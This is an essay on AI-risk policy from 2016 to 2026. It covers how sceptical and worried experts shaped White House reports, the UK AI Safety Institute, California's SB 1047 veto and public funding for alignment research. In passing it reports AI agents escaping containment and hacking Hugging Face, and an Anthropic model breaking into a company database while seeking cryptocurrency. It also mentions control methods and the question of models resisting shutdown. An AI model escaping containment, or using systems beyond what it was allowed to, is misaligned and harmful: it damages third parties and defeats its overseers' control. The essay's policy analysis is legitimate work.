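In the summer of 2016, the Obama administration asked for advice on AI through five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. It published its conclusions that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council's technology committee decided that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

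The committee said it agreed with "the private-sector expert community" that AI as broadly capable as a person was at least decades away. It also argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, since the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety. This reasoning lets officials act without settling who is right about extinction, but only on measures that are worthwhile either way. A limit on training powerful models, for example, makes much more sense if the fears are justified.

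MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces extracts from the advice. MIRI, the research institute that Nate Soares now leads, chose the extracts and wanted the government to take long-term risk seriously, but it included plenty of sceptics. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, told the White House that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery complained about "celebrity non-experts". The US Chamber of Commerce said that fears of rogue AI depended on the idea that machines could become sentient, a misunderstanding, as Russell's example of the coffee robot shows. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reported that many speakers at the first two workshops wanted to focus on short-term concerns.

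The sceptics' influence is better documented here than in most later cases because the committee cited expert opinion as a reason, though it cited a consensus rather than any famous person's remark. The committee might have reached the same conclusion without hearing from anyone, since AI in 2016 could do very little outside narrow tasks. It was also arguably more confident than its own evidence allowed. The letter introducing the report called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, but the report cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave it at least an even chance by 2040, 24 years away.

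President Obama told *Wired* at about the same time that it would be prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence. He said that if people could see it coming over several decades, later generations could "figure it out". LeCun said something similar in Paris seven years later, but did not call for monitoring.

None of this led officials to reject alignment research. The AAAI, in the same response that doubted superintelligence, asked the government to create and fund a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wrote that public funding could help researchers learn to align AI with its users' values before serious problems occurred. The administration recommended research on how to manage the challenges of more capable AI, and gave details in a companion document, NITRD's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*. (NITRD coordinates federal research on computing.)

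The plan warned that the goals programmed into a system might not match what its programmer intended. It called for research on systems that check whether an AI is still pursuing its designers' goals, on ways for AI to learn what its users value, and on safeguards that a self-modifying system could not remove. It also called for "confinement strategies" to keep a system from escaping while people were still evaluating it, something OpenAI and Anthropic failed to do in 2026. The plan set research priorities but allocated no money to them. MIRI called the main report "very promising", even though the committee had set aside concerns about superintelligence.

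### Britain between alarm and opportunity

The best-documented influence on the British government was a warning, the statement in which scientists and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October 2023. The following week he hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and his government confirmed that it would turn an existing taskforce into an AI Safety Institute.

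The statement can't explain all of this. Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI, and the government had announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April, five weeks before the statement, according to the timeline in the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). At that point, the taskforce was supposed to build up Britain's own AI capability as well as encourage safe models. By September it had a new name and a stated role in evaluating risks from the most advanced AI. The warnings of 2023 therefore seem to have influenced what the money was for more than the decision to spend it.

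The Lords' Communications and Digital Committee thought the change had gone too far. Whittaker, in *Large language models and generative AI*, calls the committee's need to address both the opportunities and the risks a "Goldilocks problem". Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the language-model company Cohere, told the committee that he did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Russell told it that such models were "a piece of the puzzle" and that he couldn't be certain researchers would need more than 20 years to find the rest. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, was among those who said existential risk was distracting people from more immediate dangers.

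The committee concluded that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years and were highly unlikely to do so within ten. It hoped concern about them would decline and told the government to "rebalance" towards innovation. The committee cited the sceptics in its footnotes, so their influence on its advice is documented, but it was at least as worried that Britain would fall behind commercially. It relied heavily on Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who considered AI safety important but thought ministers had gone into a "tunnel" of safety and security risks.

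The committee also cited Russell when it questioned the government's focus on making "AI systems safe" at the expense of innovation. It quoted his words accurately but used them to support a point he had not made. Russell had argued that developers were trying to make existing AI systems safe when they should be designing "safe AI systems", and he wanted more fundamental safety research.

Despite its scepticism, the committee asked the AI Safety Institute to assess, as "an immediate priority", how AI might cause a catastrophe and what the warning signs would be. It also wanted the institute to find ways of encouraging developers to make systems safe by design. It described the danger of AI agents that could move around the internet partly on their own, carry out sophisticated attacks and use payment systems, though research suggested that such agents did not yet exist. In 2026, one of Anthropic's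 models broke into a company's database after looking for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. The harm was far below the committee's threshold for a catastrophe, roughly 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in damage, but the incident shows that a reassuring forecast can quickly go out of date.

The committee had wanted the institute to appoint ethicists and social scientists and to study discrimination, but ministers do not seem to have taken this advice. The Lords did not debate the report until 21 November 2024, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), after a Labour government had taken office. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Five months later the institute announced a fund for alignment research.

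### The veto of SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 set worried scientists against sceptics more directly. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down models under their control. A press release on the California State Senate website pointed out that the two most cited AI researchers, Bengio and Hinton, supported the bill. LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", opposed it.

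Li argued that the bill would penalise developers who publish their models, and would harm universities and small companies, which already struggled to keep up with the technology giants. CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, opposed the bill and relayed her argument to its readers the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. It also publicised a statement by University of California researchers and a letter from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, who thought the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected proven harms such as discrimination (CalChamber (2024)). One documented way scientists' objections reached the political debate was therefore through a lobby that selected the ones it found useful.

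Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even basic uses of a large system, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

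Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public, and did not accept Lofgren's argument that the danger was hypothetical. Like Li, he worried about innovation, but his main objection was that small models, which the bill left out, could be just as dangerous as large ones. The obvious remedy, regulating small models too, would burden the universities and start-ups Li wanted to protect.

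There is better evidence that Newsom respected Li's opinion. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that on the day of the veto, he announced that experts in the field would advise the state on AI safeguards. Li was one of them. Li may have persuaded him, or he may have wanted an eminent adviser who already agreed with him.

Lobbying explains the veto at least as well. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes strong resistance in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI. The start-up investor Y Combinator had criticised the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (*Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, Silicon Republic, 2024). Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.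 The scientists plausibly made the veto easier to defend, but no document shows that they caused it.

The veto probably reduced demand for alignment research, since under the bill companies would have needed evidence that their precautions worked. Li and her fellow advisers published a report in March 2025, and that September Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to California Compute's *Fei-Fei Li*, the report directly shaped the law. Li helped defeat one set of safety rules in 2024 and contributed to another in 2025, so it would be wrong to class her as an opponent of AI safety.

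### Washington since 2025

Several people who dismiss AI risk have made AI policy in Donald Trump's second administration. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes the summit as a move away from existential risk and supports that move, arguing that officials with limited resources should spend most of their time on more urgent dangers. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

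The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. David Sacks, who later denounced a "Doomer Industrial Complex", was one of the three officials who signed its introduction. The plan nevertheless acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness. It also called for the renamed institute to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

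The plan justified this research by arguing that the military can't safely rely on a model where lives are at stake if people can't predict what it will do. That argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, so a government that considers an AI takeover absurd can still accept it.

This policy is hard to attribute to any scientist or executive. Trump called AI risk a hoax while talking to Jensen Huang in September 2026, but by then his administration had been opposing AI safety rules for 20 months. Scribner reports that officials cite competition with China, which would explain most of the policy even if Huang and LeCun had never spoken about AI risk.

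Campaign money may also explain why Congress has done little. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, quotes a complaint that the AI industry spends "huge amounts of money" on defeating candidates who want to regulate it. Fear of that spending could keep politicians from acting even if they don't believe AI is safe.

### After the Hugging Face hack

The hack of Hugging Face gave American officials something more concrete to respond to than warnings or dismissals. The White House said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, 23 July). By 10 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He called it reckless that the company had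 continued testing after detecting the behaviour.

Trump made his "hoax" remarks four days after Stanciuc's report, but other officials do not appear to have taken them as an instruction to drop their investigations. In November, *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) still listed Hawley's inquiry, along with others by the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. The last three are Republicans. An official can evidently reject the idea of an AI takeover and still investigate a company whose AI has hacked another company.

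Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took that position a week after Trump's remarks. He told CNBC that the hack "is the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). He also said that the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies, according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. LeCun gave a similar account of the hack in an interview, but it can't have been Bessent's source because Forlini published it on 1 October, ten days after Bessent spoke.

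Blaming the managers could help alignment research or harm it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that words like "rogue" and "misaligned" can thwart investigations by drawing attention away from people's decisions. OpenAI's managers did choose how to train, test and contain the agents. But investigators who looked only at the managers might never ask why the agents attacked another company, and alignment researchers need to know that.

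If companies have to pay for the damage their AI does, they have a reason to prevent it. That works reasonably well for an incident like this one, but less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can expect to lose only $500 million a year. Alignment research that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion a year to the public and $250 million to the company. If the research cost $1 billion a year, the company would lose money on it, so somebody else would have to pay or the law would have to require it.

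British Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded to the events of 2026 with a speech on 30 November, calling on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The Prime Minister's Office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

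Researchers and company heads had voiced Burnham's fear of AI that improves itself for years, so they plausibly influenced him, though the hacks are at least as likely an explanation. Burnham will now chair a Cabinet committee on the concern that the Lords committee had hoped would decline. However, he has not promised legislation soon and has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. An agreement to keep humans in control would also depend on research into how to do it, which the agreement would not by itself fund.

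### Public money for alignment research

Britain has the clearest record of explicitly funding alignment research. The AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities, including the Canadian government, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026, contributions from OpenAI and others had increased the fund to £27 million, and it had made its first 60 grants.

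The institute's own budget is much larger. Ministers told the Lords committee that it would receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, mostly for safety research. Much of that work is testing models for dangerous abilities, which helps identify risks but doesn't align the models. Of the £35.5 million budgeted for 2023–24, 86.6% was for capital spending, mainly on things like computers. That left less than £5 million for salaries and other running costs, so the budget could pay for rather few researchers despite its size.

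The table shows some of the main public commitments. They cover different periods, and some include private money.

| Programme | Amount | Date | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $10.9 million | 2023 | University research on AI that behaves safely in unfamiliar conditions |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About £400 million by the end of the decade | 2023 | Testing of models and safety research |
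| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do |
| AI Action Plan (US) | None stated | July 2025 | Interpretability, control and robustness |
| Technical assistance for AI safety (EU) | About €9 million | 2025 | Methods for assessing dangers, including loss of control |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £15 million, later £27 million | July 2025, February 2026 | Alignment research by name |
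| LawZero (Canada and Germany) | CAN$300 million | 2026 | AI without goals of its own |

Even the larger sums are small compared with what governments spend to make AI more powerful or more widely available. In 2023, Britain announced £1.4 billion for a supercomputer and other computing facilities, about three and a half times the institute's budget for the rest of the decade.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the American programme in the table, and Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of alignment research, helped pay for it. Officials who attack effective altruism are therefore attacking a movement whose money has supplemented the government's own grants. It would be a loss if such partnerships ended, but there is no public evidence yet that the attacks have ended any.

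Ordinary budget politics may have threatened university researchers more than dismissals of AI risk did. For 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's total budget by more than half, although Congress refused most of the cut. Any alignment researcher who depended on the NSF would have been at risk, whatever the president thought about AI takeover.

The European Union seems to have no equivalent of the Alignment Project. The Commission put the contract in the table out to tender in 2025 to help enforce the EU's AI Act, and it pays more for measuring dangers than for making models safer. The EU mostly supports alignment research through rules. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, which include loss of control under the code of practice that explains how to comply. These rules could lead companies to spend far more than €9 million, but the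 companies would choose the research and might not publish it.

### Alignment research under other names

Governments that dismiss AI risk still ask for alignment research under other names, and sometimes fund it. DARPA invited proposals for its Explainable AI programme in August 2016, two months before the White House set aside concerns about superintelligence. British ministers announced £54 million for "secure and trustworthy" AI research in June 2023. The American Action Plan's "interpretability" and "control" are both established parts of alignment researchers' work. Control here means finding ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but more trusted model check its actions.

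Whether such a programme helps depends on what it studies. Suppose the military pays researchers to find out why a model mistakes a lorry for a tank. If they develop a general method for tracing a model's reasons, others could use it to look for deception. If they only make the model more resistant to camouflage, the result would help the military but be of little use with a model that pursues the wrong goal. A useful test for any grant is whether its results would still matter if the system were very capable and its aims differed from its developers'.

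Neutral names make research easier for politicians to support. A minister who thinks talk of extinction is science fiction can approve a budget for reliability without seeming to change position, and Republicans in Congress can support security research without siding with people Trump has mocked. The AAAI's "AI Safety Engineering" was an early attempt at a neutral name, and the White House seems to have had no difficulty with it.

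But some questions don't fit under the new names. A programme on reliability might not fund a study of whether models would resist being switched off, since no current customer has that problem. Officials can also use a change of name to change the work. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the American institute had sent outside scientists a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety" and included a request to work on reducing "ideological bias". In this case a government's attitude changed what it asked researchers to do, though the request was about politics in chatbots' answers and not about whether AI could escape control.

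### What officials know, and who tells them

The best survey evidence on officials' views comes from local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, an increase of 18 points with a margin of error of about 6. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties.

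ChatGPT, the pause letter and extensive news coverage arrived between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT's release may have been important but can't rule out other causes. LeCun and other sceptics also spoke out during those months but didn't prevent the rise. The rise might have been larger without them, but the surveys can't show this because they included no question about which experts officials had heard or believed.

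Across both surveys, 72% of the officials supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. But 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed. Officials who feel poorly informed have good reason to rely on elite cues, so a confident expert on either side could influence them considerably. Local officials don't fund alignment research, though, and members of Congress have larger staffs and many more lobbyists competing for their attention.

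ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, also reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025) that very few of the parliamentarians it met were up to date on AI or its risks. ControlAI has an interest in showing that its briefings are needed and effective, and the politicians who agreed to meet it were probably more open to its message than those who did not.

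CalChamber, which opposed SB 1047, publicised scientists' objections to the bill. Legislators who heard only from CalChamber, or only from the bill's supporters, might not have learned that eminent researchers were divided, with Hinton and Bengio in favour. An expert's effect on policy therefore depends partly on who presents the expert's statement to legislators, and lobbyists seldom publish records of those meetings.
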